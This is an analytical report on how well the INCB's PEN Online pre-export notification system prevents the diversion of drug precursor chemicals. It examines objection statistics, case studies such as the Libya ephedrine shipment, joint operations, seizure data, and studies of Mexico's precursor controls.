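Officials need a figure to compare with the quantity in each notice, and estimates of annual legitimate requirements provide one. The number of governments with at least one estimate on file rose from 157 in 2014 to 185 in 2023 and was still 185 in November 2024. Together they had provided 910 estimates, or about five each.

The total of 185 makes the data look more current than they are, because a government stays in the count even if it never revises its figures. The INCB reported that only 84 countries and territories updated or reconfirmed an estimate in the year before the 2024 report. The other 101 or so were relying on older figures. The Board singled out more than 45 countries and territories for outdated figures, some of which had missed only one annual update and others several.

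An estimate that is too high can hide excess orders, but one that is too low also causes problems. If a country's demand has doubled since its last estimate, legitimate orders will exceed the estimate every year, and officials may get used to approving them. A warning that an order exceeds the estimate would then be much less useful for catching a suspicious one.

Some governments tell the INCB that their industries use a chemical but do not estimate how much they need, so the exporting authority has no figure to check shipments against. The Board has invited governments to review how they calculate their estimates and to tell it what method they use. Without knowing the method, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a high estimate reflects real medical demand or a generous guess.

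Governments also voluntarily give the INCB confidential data on lawful trade and use. By November 2024, 109 governments had supplied trade data and 95 had supplied information on uses or requirements for at least one chemical in the tables. These data can help the secretariat recognise an unusual order, even for a chemical such as acetic anhydride, for which the Commission has not requested annual estimates. When a country supplies neither estimates nor trade data, the secretariat has little to compare an order with except earlier notices, which may include orders from traffickers.

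## How many shipments are objected to and stopped

Importing authorities objected to about 2,750 of 34,400 PEN Online notices (8 per cent) in the year to 1 November 2024, up from 5 per cent the year before. According to the INCB's *Precursors* (2025), the annual report for 2024, the authorities raised most of these objections for administrative reasons, and most of the shipments later went ahead when no evidence of a crime emerged. The objection rate is therefore a poor measure of how often the system catches traffickers. Governments also report stopped shipments on form D, but those records are too incomplete to provide a better measure.

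### Objections since 2018

The rate has moved between just under 5 and 8 per cent in the precursors reports that the INCB has published since 2018.

| Year to 1 November | Notices | Share objected to | Approximate number of objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | over 35,000 | 6% (average of several years) | 2,100 |
| 2020 | 30,000 to 35,000 | 7% | 2,100 to 2,450 |
| 2021 | over 34,200 | under 6% | up to 2,050 |
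| 2022 | 35,000 | under 5% | up to 1,750 |
| 2023 | 32,000 | 5% | 1,600 |
| 2024 | 34,400 | 8% | 2,750 |

The last column multiplies the two before it. For 2020, the number of notices is the INCB's usual annual range.

Between 2023 and 2024 the number of objections rose by about 70 per cent. Notices rose by about 7 per cent, which is more than the "slight increase" the INCB described but too little for growth in trade to explain much of the change. The 1,150 or so extra objections equal about 3 per cent of all notices. A single large importing country could have produced them by starting to reject every notice that lacked a permit number. The rise is therefore weak evidence that traffickers became more active or officials more alert.

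UN News (2026) reported about 34,000 shipments for 2025. If importing authorities objected to 5 to 8 per cent of them, that would be about 1,700 to 2,700 shipments.

### Paperwork and suspicion

In its report for 2020, the INCB said the most common problem was that the exporting authority had left the import authorisation number off the notice. The importing official objects, the exporting authority supplies the number, and the shipment proceeds. The INCB has asked exporting authorities for years to include the number, and in 2022 it suggested attaching a copy of the permit.

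A missing permit number can mean that a clerk forgot to enter it or that the buyer has no permit, and nobody can tell which without following up. If a front company abandons its order when officials ask for a permit, the objection may stay on record as administrative even though it stopped a trafficker. Some administrative objections may therefore involve attempted diversions that nobody investigated.

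The INCB complained in its report for 2023 that some authorities were using the "objection" and "non-objection" functions interchangeably, which delayed lawful trade. It said that authorities reversed about 10 per cent of decisions. The wording is ambiguous, but if the percentage refers to objections, authorities reversed about 160 of that year's 1,600. The INCB wants officials to settle questions through the system's messaging tool before they use either function.

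Some shipments are stopped without any objection from the importing authority. An exporting authority that distrusts an order can refuse it before sending any notice. It can also send a notice stating that the goods will not leave without explicit approval, as the INCB recommends for doubtful orders. If the importing authority does not reply, the goods are not shipped.

The number of shipments that exporting countries permanently withheld after an objection is unknown. If they released more than half of the 2,750 shipments objected to in 2024, they withheld fewer than 1,375, or 4 per cent of all notified shipments. The figure could be far lower. The INCB itself may not know it, since it wrote in 2018 that it was often unclear whether a shipment went ahead after an objection.

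### Nine governments on form D

Governments can report stopped shipments on *Form D*, the INCB's annual questionnaire, in the same part as seizures, thefts and methods of diversion. Of the 115 governments that had returned the form for 2023 by November 2024, 63 reported seizures of chemicals in the two tables and 52 reported seizures of other chemicals. Only nine reported stopped imports or exports.

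The nine governments that reported stopping shipments may each have stopped one or hundreds. Form D covers a calendar year, so the closest comparison is with the roughly 1,600 objections in the year to November 2023, when 62 countries and territories sent notices. If exporters had permanently withheld even a few hundred shipments, more than nine governments would probably have reported some, unless nearly all of those shipments came from a few large exporters.

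Most of the stopped shipments reported on the forms also had administrative causes. The INCB knew of other shipments, stopped because of evidence of possible diversion, that governments had not reported on their forms. It asked governments to share such cases more systematically, citing their duty under paragraph 9 of article 12 to warn one another. If they don't, a buyer that one country has turned away can place the same order in another, where officials have no reason to be suspicious.

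The single count of nine cannot show a trend, and fewer governments are returning the form or reporting seizures. According to the INCB, by 1 November 2021, 122 states had returned the form for 2020 and 88 governments had reported seizures of chemicals in the tables. For 2023, the corresponding figures were 115 and 63. A fall in reported stops over this period could therefore reflect poorer reporting.

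### Why suspicious stops might be rare

Neither record gives the number of shipments stopped on suspicion, but nothing in them suggests it is large. If it is small, traffickers may have given up on notified trade or moved to other routes, or importing authorities may be missing suspicious orders.

A system that deterred traffickers would have few shipments to stop, because a trafficker who expects officials to check the buyer has little reason to order half a ton of pseudoephedrine under a false name. The INCB takes a version of this view. It wrote in 2023 that better control and monitoring had, over many years, turned diversion from a problem of international trade into an essentially domestic one.

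Some traffickers evidently still try to divert precursors from international trade. In *Operation Pseudonym 2024*, its invitation to a joint operation, the INCB mentioned possible diversions of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from international trade, as well as suspected shipments in 2024 that had drawn objections in PEN Online and led to investigations. A decline in international diversion does not prove that notices caused it, because traffickers could have changed suppliers when cheaper or less closely watched substitutes became available.

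The INCB's account of the change also supports the second explanation, since traffickers who switch to domestic sources have moved to another route. PEN Online would also miss sales within the EU, even if it worked perfectly, because the EU's notice rule applies only to exports from the EU. A 2020 European Commission evaluation, summarised by the INCB, found that traffickers were still diverting acetic anhydride within the EU despite a 2013 rule requiring its end users to register. In a German case, also from 2020, a supplier to the car industry had bought chemicals in bulk from several European traders and smuggled them into the Netherlands.

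PEN Online would show few suspicious orders whether traffickers had been deterred or had changed their route, but the two would affect the total supply differently. If traffickers replace every lost shipment from a domestic source, advance notice has at most made their work more expensive. Records of where seized chemicals came from would help to show how much traffickers replace, but on their forms for 2020 most governments reported only the quantities seized.

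The INCB's report for 2022 provides more direct evidence that importing authorities miss suspicious orders. It described a few cases in which a prompt reply had prevented possible trafficking, and others in which dubious exports had gone ahead because no prompt reply came. Investigators had to pursue those shipments after they had left. The INCB says the established practice is to take 7 to 15 working days to check a buyer and reply.

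Many notices get no reply. The INCB reported that in 2020 importing authorities viewed about 90 per cent of notices and answered about 78 per cent "of them". The unanswered share was therefore about 22 per cent if "them" means all notices, or about 30 per cent if it means only those viewed. At those rates, between 7,600 and 10,300 of the 34,400 notices in 2024 would have gone unanswered, about three to four times the number of objections. Since silence can mean approval, many of these notices must have concerned honest buyers, but some could have concerned front companies.

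The INCB reported in 2018 that authorities without clear national rules sometimes had difficulty objecting even to suspicious exports. It raised the problem in connection with medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which fall outside the treaty's notice requirement. These medicines accounted for 65 per cent of the notified transactions in the two substances between 2016 and 2018.

All three explanations are probably partly true. The INCB has documented failures to reply and the use of domestic sources. The main evidence that notices deter traffickers is the decline of international diversion, which could also have other causes.

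### The INCB's case for the system

The strongest argument for PEN Online is that the effort of checking a notice is small compared with the harm a single shipment can do. The fentanyl precursor stopped in March 2025 could have yielded 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl, according to a press release from United Nations in Ukraine. Even a few such stops could justify many years of routine messages. Governments also seem to find the system useful. In 2016, 98 per cent of the member states that answered a survey reported using it, up from 86 per cent in 2010–2011, according to the INCB.

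In its 2025 slides for the chemical industry, the INCB presented the March shipment under the heading "success stories", together with the number of shipments monitored in 2024. The case shows that the system can work, but the INCB chose it, and the monitoring total measures only activity, so neither shows how often the system works. A fair assessment would also need to include the dubious shipments that left without a reply, which the INCB has mentioned but not counted.

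Official summaries claim less for PEN Online than the phrase "success stories" suggests. In a list of the INCB's results for 2024, the United Nations (2025) credits PICS, the incident-sharing system, with preventing the diversion of nearly 2,600 tons of precursors, but credits PEN Online only with monitoring shipments. The UN News article's description of diversion as "very low" refers to lawfully produced narcotic drugs, which come under a different control system.

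The objection rate can't show whether the INCB's claim is right, because supporters and critics can each explain a change in either direction. Supporters could take a fall to 5 per cent as a sign that traffickers are staying away, and a rise to 8 per cent as a sign that officials are paying closer attention. Critics could as easily blame the fall on neglect and the rise on missing permit numbers. Testing the claim would require knowing what happened to individual shipments.

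### Data that would separate the explanations

The simplest improvement would be to record the reason for every objection, whether the goods eventually left, and what any investigation found. At 2,750 objections a year, authorities worldwide would have about 11 to record each working day. The INCB already urges governments to treat objections as the starting point for investigations. Published totals by reason and outcome would show how many objections were purely clerical and how many involved a false buyer or permit. The totals should also include orders that exporting authorities refuse before sending a notice.

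Outcomes of objections would still not cover shipments that nobody questioned. To examine those, investigators could take a random sample of unanswered notices and check whether each buyer exists, placed the order and received the goods. If they checked 400 of 10,000 notices and found four front companies, that would suggest about 100 such shipments in total, with a plausible range of roughly 25 to 250. If they found none, there could still be up to about 75, but widespread failure to notice false buyers would be unlikely. The low count would then have to come mainly from traffickers being deterred or changing routes, or from genuine companies diverting part of what they buy, which this check could miss.

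The sample should also include answered notices. If false buyers were more common among unanswered notices, traffickers might be choosing destinations where they expect no one to check.

The INCB could also test these explanations by comparing objections to Egyptian shipments before and after Egypt's rule against shipping without explicit approval took effect, leaving out objections over missing paperwork. A clear rise in well-founded suspicions would suggest that importing authorities had been overlooking bad orders. If suspicions stayed rare even though officials were checking the buyers, the other two explanations would be more likely. But suspicions could also stay rare because officials were approving shipments without checking them.

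## Individual cases and joint operations

Accounts of single shipments can supply some of the details missing from the objection totals, such as who noticed a problem, how they noticed it, and whether the goods could still be intercepted. In March 2025, governments kept three tons of a fentanyl precursor from traffickers. A year earlier, traffickers had apparently obtained a ton of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine that France had notified for export to Libya.

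### Three tons of a fentanyl precursor

The chemical in the March 2025 case, 1-boc-4-piperidone, was one of the 18 additions to Table I and had been under international control for only three months. Until December 2024, notice of its shipments was voluntary, so the same order could have left some countries that autumn without anyone telling the buyer's government.

The public accounts of what happened next are short. The INCB first described the case in its July 2025 slides, which give the chemical, the quantity and the year. In February 2026 the UN Information Service added the month, and Mishra added an estimate in doses. None gives the exporting country, the destination or the reason for suspicion. The INCB may be protecting an investigation, or may not want traffickers to learn which detail gave them away.

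The accounts also leave out who stopped the shipment, which matters for judging the system. If the importing authority found that the buyer did not exist, the exchange between governments worked as the treaty intends. If the INCB secretariat linked the order to others elsewhere, it could do so because it sees notices from around the world, an arrangement article 12 does not provide for. If the exporting authority refused the order based on its own files, an ordinary export licence requirement might also have stopped it.

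Officials probably could not reject the order just because of the chemical involved, because the INCB slides do not list 1-boc-4-piperidone among the precursors with no known lawful use. The quantity may have attracted attention. In an INCB chart of worldwide seizures from 2016 to 2023, annual seizures of each of the five fentanyl precursors then under control were below one ton.

### From three tons to 1.6 billion doses

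Mishra equates the INCB's estimate of 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl with 700 million to 1.6 billion doses, which implies about two milligrams per dose. Two milligrams is a commonly cited estimate of the amount that can kill a person with no opioid tolerance, and the article's headline calls the doses lethal.

The result is an upper bound on the harm the stop prevented. It assumes producers would have turned all three tons into fentanyl at the highest estimated yield, and police would have seized none of it. It also treats every two milligrams as a potential death, so a single kilogram would kill 500,000 people. In practice, regular users consume much of the supply, and many of them tolerate larger doses. The number of doses therefore measures the quantity of the drug, not the number of lives saved.

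The estimate also assumes the traffickers could not replace what they lost. A US prosecution suggests they might have found another seller. According to the DEA's *India-Based Chemical Company and Top Employees Indicted for Unlawful Import*, the defendants sold an undercover agent 25 kilograms of the same chemical in March 2024 and another 25 in August. They then allegedly negotiated a sale of four tons, half for Sinaloa in Mexico and half for the United States. The indictment does not connect these dealings with the shipment in the INCB's case, and the four tons do not measure real demand, because the buyer was an agent. But if the allegations are true, at least one company was willing to supply more than the traffickers in the INCB's case lost.

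The alleged sales took place before the chemical was added to Table I. Even now, an exporter that knows its customer makes fentanyl has a strong reason to mislabel the goods and avoid applying for an authorisation. Without an application, the authorities would have nothing to enter in PEN Online.

### A ton notified for Libya

In early January 2024, the French authorities used PEN Online to give notice of a shipment to Libya of 500 kilograms of ephedrine and 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine, both as raw material. The INCB identified the shipment as suspicious. The companies in France and Libya appeared to be new to this trade, and the order was about three times the average of 330 kilograms per notice for the two chemicals that year. The INCB also knew of earlier suspicious shipments of pseudoephedrine to Libya from other countries, which French officials may not have known about.

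These signs led to inquiries with the governments concerned. The Libyan authorities found that the competent office had never issued the import permit, which was a forgery. They objected through PEN Online before France's deadline.

The French authorities had meanwhile received an email, apparently from an official at Libya's Ministry of Health, confirming that the order was legitimate. They had already released the goods when the objection reached them. The shipment never arrived in Libya, and there was no record of it leaving the European Union. The INCB believes that the goods were diverted inside the EU, and investigators were still looking for them when it wrote its report.

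The exchange of messages itself went well. France sent the notice before export, and Libya checked the permit and answered on time. Libya had not returned form D for at least ten years, so a government with a poor reporting record may still answer its notices.

The system failed because the French authorities accepted an answer sent by email instead of through PEN Online. The platform's restricted access gives some assurance about who is replying, much more than an email does. The INCB does not say whether an outsider invented the message or a real official sent it. In either case, French officials could have asked the Libyan competent authority to confirm it through the platform or by telephone, using the contact details in the INCB's directory.

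If France had applied the rule Egypt uses for its own exports, which requires explicit approval through PEN Online, the goods would not have left. France could also have waited until the end of the reply period despite the email, since the objection came before the deadline. Under the EU's 15-working-day period, waiting would delay some legitimate shipments by up to three weeks. That delay seems acceptable when a first-time exporter is selling a ton of methamphetamine precursors to a first-time importer.

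Checking the quantity might have stopped the order even earlier. According to the INCB, Libya had no lawful need for either chemical as raw material. It is unclear whether Libya's published estimate of its requirements reflected this. Governments mostly submit their estimates on form D, so the figure may have been old.

### What the notice left out

A notice describes a planned export but doesn't record where the goods go after the exporting authority releases them. Libyan officials could establish that nothing had arrived, but they couldn't track a lorry through France or across another EU border. The EU's notice rule doesn't cover sales between member states, so anyone who collected the goods in France could have moved them to another member state without triggering a new notice.

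If the French authority had required a customs exit record within a few days of the planned dispatch, as proof that the goods had left the EU, it would have learned early that they were missing. This would not have prevented the diversion, but investigators could have started while the evidence was still recent.

The notice also could not show whether the seller was honest. The public account does not establish whether the French company took part in the diversion or was deceived, and only the French authorities could have inspected its premises and past business.

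### Similar orders that did not get through

In May 2024 Kenya objected to a shipment of 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine that India had notified through PEN Online. Kenya had not issued the buyer an import permit, and India began an investigation. The order resembled the pseudoephedrine part of the Libyan order in quantity and paperwork, but this time the goods apparently had not left India when Kenya objected.

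India also reported eight stopped shipments of raw ephedrine or pseudoephedrine for 2023, totaling more than two tons. Two of them, carrying nearly a ton of pseudoephedrine between them, were bound for Yemen. The objection to these two was that the appropriate office had not issued the permits. The permits could have been forged, or an honest buyer could have gone to the wrong ministry. The INCB does not report what happened to either buyer, so it would be premature to count the two tons as prevented diversions.

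In all these cases, the traffickers relied on a permit that the importing government could check against its own files. Officials have a much harder task when a genuine company with valid papers supplies traffickers.

In 2023 the authorities of Czechia, Poland, Romania and Slovakia broke up a criminal group responsible for at least 4.7 tons of methamphetamine. A Romanian company had supplied medicines containing ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Romania's estimated annual requirement for raw ephedrine rose from one ton in 2021 to more than eight tons in 2022, then fell to zero after the group was broken up. The INCB thinks the company's stated needs may explain the rise. A two-ton order, double the 2021 estimate, would have looked small against the 2022 estimate.

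In another case, an Indian company made 3.96 million capsules for South Sudan. Each was supposed to contain 120 milligrams of pseudoephedrine, for a total of about 475 kilograms, but laboratory tests on samples found none. The authorities arrested the company's director on charges of diverting the 475 kilograms. The treaty does not require a notice for such medicines. Even if India had sent one, the buyer, product and quantity could all have matched the paperwork, and South Sudan would have had to test the capsules to discover the fraud.

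### Checking every shipment for a set period

These cases don't show how often diversion happens. They show only that governments can use a notice to keep a shipment from traffickers, as in March 2025, and that a notified shipment can still disappear, as in the Libyan case. Officials know at once when they stop a shipment, but they learn of a successful diversion only if somebody looks for the missing goods. The known cases therefore probably include a larger share of the stops than of the diversions.

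Joint operations reduce this problem. In an operation, governments agree to monitor a particular chemical closely for a set period and to verify the shipments they notify to one another. When they find a false order or seize a consignment, they trace it back to the company that supplied it.

Operation Purple began in 1999 and covered potassium permanganate, which is used to make cocaine. Operation Topaz followed in 2001 and covered acetic anhydride, which is used to make heroin. Both chemicals have large legal markets, so most of the work was confirming that sales were legal. Governments reported seizing 615 tons of acetic anhydride from 2001 to 2005, but that total includes shipments police found without help from Topaz, so it does not measure the operation's success.

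Project Prism extended the approach to the precursors of synthetic drugs such as methamphetamine. The INCB (2006) described Purple, Topaz and Prism as its three international activities and credited them with furthering governments' efforts. It later combined Purple and Topaz into Project Cohesion, which deals with the precursors of cocaine and heroin.

The INCB (2009) made a stronger claim for its joint initiatives, writing that exchanging data on trade, diversions and seizures had led to rising seizures of acetic anhydride, better monitoring of suspicious transactions and the discovery of trafficking networks. The discovery of networks is the most persuasive evidence, because one government probably could not have traced an international chain of suppliers alone. Rising seizures are weaker evidence, because they could also result from more trafficking or from more police work unrelated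 to the operations.

An Indian investigation that began with 50 kilograms of pseudoephedrine intended for Australia and New Zealand illustrates how tracing can uncover earlier shipments. According to the INCB, investigators arrested three people and found that about 3,500 kilograms had gone out in 45 shipments over the previous three years. In its account, the INCB does not say whether the authorities had notified any of those shipments, and smugglers would have had good reason to avoid notification.

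Prism and Cohesion still exist, but much of their work is now passing on warnings. A task force of 13 governments and five international or regional bodies steers them. Each participating country names a contact person, who receives alerts about suspicious shipments, diversions and new precursors. In the year to November 2024 the INCB issued three special alerts under the projects, none of which arose from a pre-export notification. One was about new Chinese controls, another about the theft of a tank container of acetic anhydride in the Netherlands, and the third about seizures of procaine, a local anaesthetic, and the discovery of illicit laboratories there.

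Time-limited operations continue within this framework. In 2007, Prism's Operation Crystal Flow monitored precursor shipments between the Americas, Africa and West Asia. In its report for 2023, the INCB described Operations Backup and Insight as practical additions to police work and called on companies and governments to report suspicious transactions more systematically.

### Operation Pseudonym

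The INCB launched Operation Pseudonym on 1 October 2024, after diversions of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in Africa, Asia and Europe. For three months, 60 countries and territories and four international or regional organisations checked whether shipments of the two chemicals were legitimate. The checks also covered medicines containing the chemicals and, where possible, domestic trade. Participants also traced suspicious shipments and seizures back to the point of diversion.

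The task was large but manageable. In the year to 1 November 2024, exporting countries sent 5,506 notices through PEN Online for almost 1,700 tons of pseudoephedrine and 102 tons of ephedrine. At that rate, countries would send nearly 1,400 notices worldwide in three months, an average of about 23 per participant if every notice went to a participant.

However, many important trading countries did not take part. Of the ten countries with the largest planned imports of pseudoephedrine, the INCB lists only the United States, Türkiye and Canada as participants. Egypt, Switzerland and Pakistan, which ranked second to fourth, are missing. Coverage was better for ephedrine, with six of the ten largest importers taking part. France and Libya were also absent, although one of the recent incidents involving these chemicals concerned them. Two European Commission departments participated, which may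 have given the operation some information about French trade.

The INCB deferred the results to its precursors report for 2025, and its 2024 report does not give the number of shipments checked, stopped or seized. To estimate how common diversion is, a reader would need the number of shipments that participants verified, the number with a false buyer or permit, and the number that were diversion attempts. A total of tons seized would be much less useful, because it would leave out how many legitimate shipments officials had examined.

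The estimate would apply only to the trade the operation covered. The INCB chose these chemicals because it already suspected diversion, so the rate is probably higher than for precursors in general. But a trafficker who heard about the operation could have waited three months before placing an order.

Even if participants verified 1,000 shipments and found no diversion, the true rate could still, by the usual statistical rule, be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or around 17 of the year's 5,506 notices. If each of those shipments were as large as the one notified for Libya, traffickers would obtain 17 tons, more than the roughly 15 tons of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine that authorities seized worldwide in 2023.

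## What seizures and outside studies show the system misses

PEN Online covers only shipments that an exporting government knows about and reports. Seizure records also include undeclared chemicals that police and customs officers find. In the year to 1 November 2024, authorities reported more than 500 incidents through PICS, the INCB's incident-sharing system. According to the INCB, these involved 147 substances, only 18 of which were under international control.

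### What authorities report through PICS

Of the other substances, 38 were on the INCB's watch list of chemicals outside the two tables. Another 76 were non-scheduled chemicals not on the watch list. Most of the rest were cutting agents and tablet fillers.

The controlled share, about 12 per cent, is a share of substances, not of incidents or tons, so a chemical that police seized once counts as much as one they seized fifty times. The share also depends on when the INCB counted, because the 18 additions to Table I took effect a month after the period ended, and authorities had been seizing some of those chemicals in large quantities. Even if all 18 were among the 147, only 36 would have been controlled, or about a quarter.

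The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on who reports them. Incidents involving equipment rose from 14 to 130 in a year, but 109 of those were pill presses and similar machines that one agency, US Customs and Border Protection, had stopped at the border. The largest group of incidents, more than 230, occurred at airports and at mail and parcel facilities. More than 85 occurred at illegal laboratories, where the chemicals were almost certainly meant for making drugs.

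Since 2019, 66 governments have reported seizures of non-scheduled chemicals. Thirty of them are in Europe, three in Africa and two in Oceania. Europe has many illegal laboratories, but it also has more forensic chemists, and officers can't report an unfamiliar powder as a precursor until someone identifies it.

### Moving to a chemical that is not listed

The tables name particular chemicals. Once a chemical is listed, exporters need to declare it and police have clear grounds to seize it, so drug makers look for a closely related, unlisted chemical that serves the same purpose. If none is on the market, a manufacturer may produce one specially for them. The INCB then has to gather evidence about the replacement and recommend it for listing, after which drug makers look for another.

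Two precursors of ecstasy came under international control in November 2019. In 2023 governments reported seizing less than 2.5 tons of the two together, but more than 42 tons of a closely related chemical that was still unlisted. These figures support the INCB's conclusion that designer precursors become less attractive to traffickers after listing, but they also suggest that traffickers replaced much of what they had lost.

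After international rules covered the two main fentanyl precursors, manufacturers similarly began to produce and ship alternatives, according to *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs listed three more precursors in 2022 and another two in 2024. In 2023, US authorities seized 2.5 tons of 1-boc-4-piperidone, one of the two not listed until 2024, on its way to Mexico. That year they also reported a small seizure of another related chemical, designed to get round the controls.

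*Drug supply, production and precursors* (2026), from the EU's drugs agency (EUDA), gives figures for the latest round of listings. Seizures of chemicals for making synthetic drugs fell by almost two thirds in a year, but the number of laboratories that police dismantled did not fall.

| European Union | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Key precursors and non-scheduled chemicals seized | 178 tons | 64 tons |
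| of which one family of amphetamine precursors | 66.1 tons | 21.6 tons |
| of which ecstasy precursors | 64.1 tons | 23.9 tons |
| Amphetamine laboratories dismantled | 93 | 110 |
| Methamphetamine laboratories dismantled | 250 | 252 |
| Ecstasy laboratories dismantled | 36 | 59 |

EU and Chinese controls are more likely causes of the fall in seizures than international listing, which the EUDA credits. The international controls applied for only the last four weeks of 2024, while EU controls on most of the same chemicals began in June and Chinese controls in September. Manufacturers may also have stopped production in anticipation. The fall was partly due to chance, since two consignments that officers found in Germany and Hungary in 2023 weighed a combined 24.5 tons. Without them, the fall would have been noticeably smaller. The 2024 total was still above the average of about 54 tons a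 year over the last decade.

It is also unclear whether the laboratories ran short. They may have had stocks or switched to chemicals that officers did not yet recognise. The INCB had seen no new alternative to the amphetamine precursors by November 2024, which it noted was unlike earlier rounds. According to the EUDA's preliminary data for 2025, new alternatives had since appeared, and Spain had seized two tons of them.

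Listing a designer precursor mainly lets police and customs seize the chemical wherever they find it. It does little for advance notice, because there are hardly any lawful shipments to report.

### Listed chemicals outside the notified trade

Traffickers also obtain listed chemicals through trade that is never notified in PEN Online. ANPP, a fentanyl precursor, is an extreme case. In the year to November 2024, exporting governments sent 17 notices for it, covering two grams, all for laboratory use. Authorities had seized more than 580 kilograms in 2023. The INCB suspects that unregistered operators or a "grey market" supplied it. Importing authorities could have checked the buyer in every notice without affecting that supply.

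Some ephedrine, too, probably never belonged to a lawful company. Pakistan seized more than five tons in 2023, all of it reportedly from Afghanistan, after seizing only 723 kilograms in the previous 13 years. Dutch officers found another two tons in Rotterdam, labelled as talcum powder, and laboratory analysis showed that it was extracted from a plant, which points to illegal production in Afghanistan. If the Pakistani seizures had the same source, nearly half of the 15 tons of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine that authorities seized worldwide in 2023 was never diverted from lawful trade.

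The treaty exempts finished medicines, so governments do not systematically send notices for them. Reported seizures of medicines containing pseudoephedrine reached nearly 1.8 tons in 2023, more than four times the 2018 figure. According to the INCB, after police broke up a group supplied by a Romanian company, criminals turned to smuggling tablets from several countries in Africa, Asia and Europe. German and Moldovan officers found some of these tablets hidden in coffee bags.

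**Domestic diversion.** Colombia seized more than 139 tons of potassium permanganate in 2023. Bolivia, Colombia and Peru together accounted for less than one per cent of the 33,000 tons in that year's notices, or under 330 tons. Illegal manufacture appears to be small, so either a large share of the lawful imports is diverted after arrival or smugglers bring the chemical in from neighbouring countries. The INCB's information suggests that domestic diversion is more likely. The importing authority may have been right to approve the original shipment, since a distributor can sell the chemical to traffickers months later.

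Acetic anhydride shows a similar pattern. The INCB reports few recent attempts to divert it from international trade and says that most known diversions began in domestic trade. Worldwide seizures have fallen since 2018, to about 23,700 litres in 2023. Advance notice may have contributed to the decline, but so may the Taliban's 2022 ban on opium poppy, which reduced Afghan opium production by 95 per cent in a year. With less opium to process, heroin producers there needed less of the chemical.

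An exporter who lies about the contents of a package avoids the advance notice. The two large consignments in Germany and Hungary were misdeclared and in transit from China to the Netherlands. German authorities have also found shipments labelled "non-dairy creamer" or "electronics", which small logistics companies forwarded to other European destinations. When customs officers at the main ports of entry became more attentive, traffickers began clearing goods elsewhere in the EU.

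*The Storefront Loophole* (Latham, 2026), a commentary for the US research group C4ADS, identified three US-registered online marketplaces that carried advertisements from nine Chinese companies. The US Treasury had sanctioned five of the companies over the drug trade. US authorities had indicted two others and seized the web addresses of the remaining two. Some advertisements offered 1-boc-4-piperidone, the precursor in the shipment stopped in March 2025, although it had been in Table I for nearly two years.

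An advertisement does not prove that a company delivered anything, and some advertisements may be scams. But a company willing to advertise the chemical openly after US sanctions is unlikely to ask its own government for an export authorisation. Latham notes that customers can still find sellers' contact details in marketplace listings after the sellers' websites are seized. In 2024, the INCB began developing software to search online markets for suspicious offers.

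### Mexico's import restrictions

The most detailed outside research concerns what happens to a drug market when a government restricts precursors. In 2005, Mexico tightened import controls on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which were the usual precursors of methamphetamine at the time. In March 2007 it closed a chemical company accused of illegally importing more than 60 tons of pseudoephedrine, and in 2008 it banned the two chemicals almost entirely. James Cunningham of the University of Arizona and several co-authors studied the effects of these measures in a series of papers.

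Their method is a form of interrupted time-series analysis. The researchers take monthly figures from before and after a control and fit a model, known as ARIMA, that predicts each month's figure from earlier ones. They then add a variable *I* that is zero before the control and one afterwards:

observed figure = figure predicted from the past + *b* × *I*

The estimate of *b* is the change associated with the control. If the earlier pattern predicts 1,000 hospital admissions a month and the number settles at 880, *b* is −120, a fall of 12 per cent. The model allows for existing trends and seasons, so it is better than simply comparing two years. It can't separate the effect of the control from the effect of something else that happened in the same month, such as a large police operation.

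In the team's first study of Mexico, admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 12 per cent after the 2005 controls, according to Medical Xpress (2010). Admissions also seemed to fall in the first months after the 2008 bans, but the study period ended too soon to measure the full effect. Cunningham called the findings the first evidence from outside the United States that precursor controls could benefit public health at home and abroad.

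Treatment admissions are an indirect measure of supply, since people often seek help long after they start using a drug. The US Department of Justice examined supply directly and found that methamphetamine production in Mexico declined in 2007 and early 2008 because of the restrictions, and that availability in the United States depended directly on Mexican production. Those dates suggest that the interruption lasted little more than a year.

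The effect on consumption may have lasted longer. In 2016 Cunningham's team published *Essential/precursor chemicals and drug consumption*, which tested whether closing the Mexican company had reduced the number of methamphetamine users in the United States. R&D World reported a possible change in the numbers in 2013, six years after the closure. Fewer people may start using a drug during a shortage, and some who stop may not return when supplies recover.

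Producers meanwhile changed their chemicals. *Mexico's precursor chemical controls* (Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, 2013) examined the emergence in the United States of less potent types of methamphetamine, which are associated with a different precursor. Weaker drugs would be a partial success for the controls, but it did not last. Forensic tests cited by the INCB in its 2024 report suggest that Mexican producers still use the alternative route, and the Board now describes their manufacture as highly efficient and industrial in scale.

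Canada introduced controls on precursor imports and exports in January 2003, but they had no measurable effect on methamphetamine-related hospital admissions. Admissions rose by about a fifth after each of two later sets of rules aimed at the domestic market.

*The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, by Giommoni, reviews twelve studies by Cunningham's team. In those studies, controls on precursors of heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine were associated with lower drug purity, fewer seizures and less demand for treatment and hospital care. Agreement across three drugs is less likely to be a coincidence, but the studies are not independent checks on one another because the same team produced them all.

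More recent evidence from Mexico is weaker. NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), from the University of Virginia, reports that observed precursor shipments declined as Mexico introduced new monitoring and port controls. It also warns that traffickers can respond with false labels, other routes and bribery, so the decline in observed shipments could mean either less trafficking or better concealment.

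### Why the Mexican results do not measure PEN Online

The Mexican studies test limits on how much anyone could import and the later closure of a major supplier. Advance notice leaves the legal quantity unchanged and helps officials find false orders within it. An importing authority could have received notice of every shipment for the supplier closed in 2007 and approved them all if the company's papers were in order.

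The studies support one assumption behind PEN Online, that drug makers can't always replace a lost precursor immediately. The effect of stopping a shipment depends on its size relative to the market and on how soon producers find another source. Closing a company accused of importing more than 60 tons is a much larger shock than stopping three tons.

There appears to be no published independent evaluation of PEN Online itself. In its February 2026 press release, the UN Information Service wrote that the INCB's notification and information-sharing tools help minimise the risk of diversion, but its only example from PEN Online was the March 2025 shipment.

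Evaluating PEN Online's effect would be difficult but possible. The system began at about the same time as Mexico's import controls, so data from Mexico alone could not separate the effects of the two. But governments asked for notices at different times, so researchers could test whether suspicious gaps between one country's recorded exports and another's recorded imports shrank after a request. They would need to account for any other controls that governments introduced at the same time.

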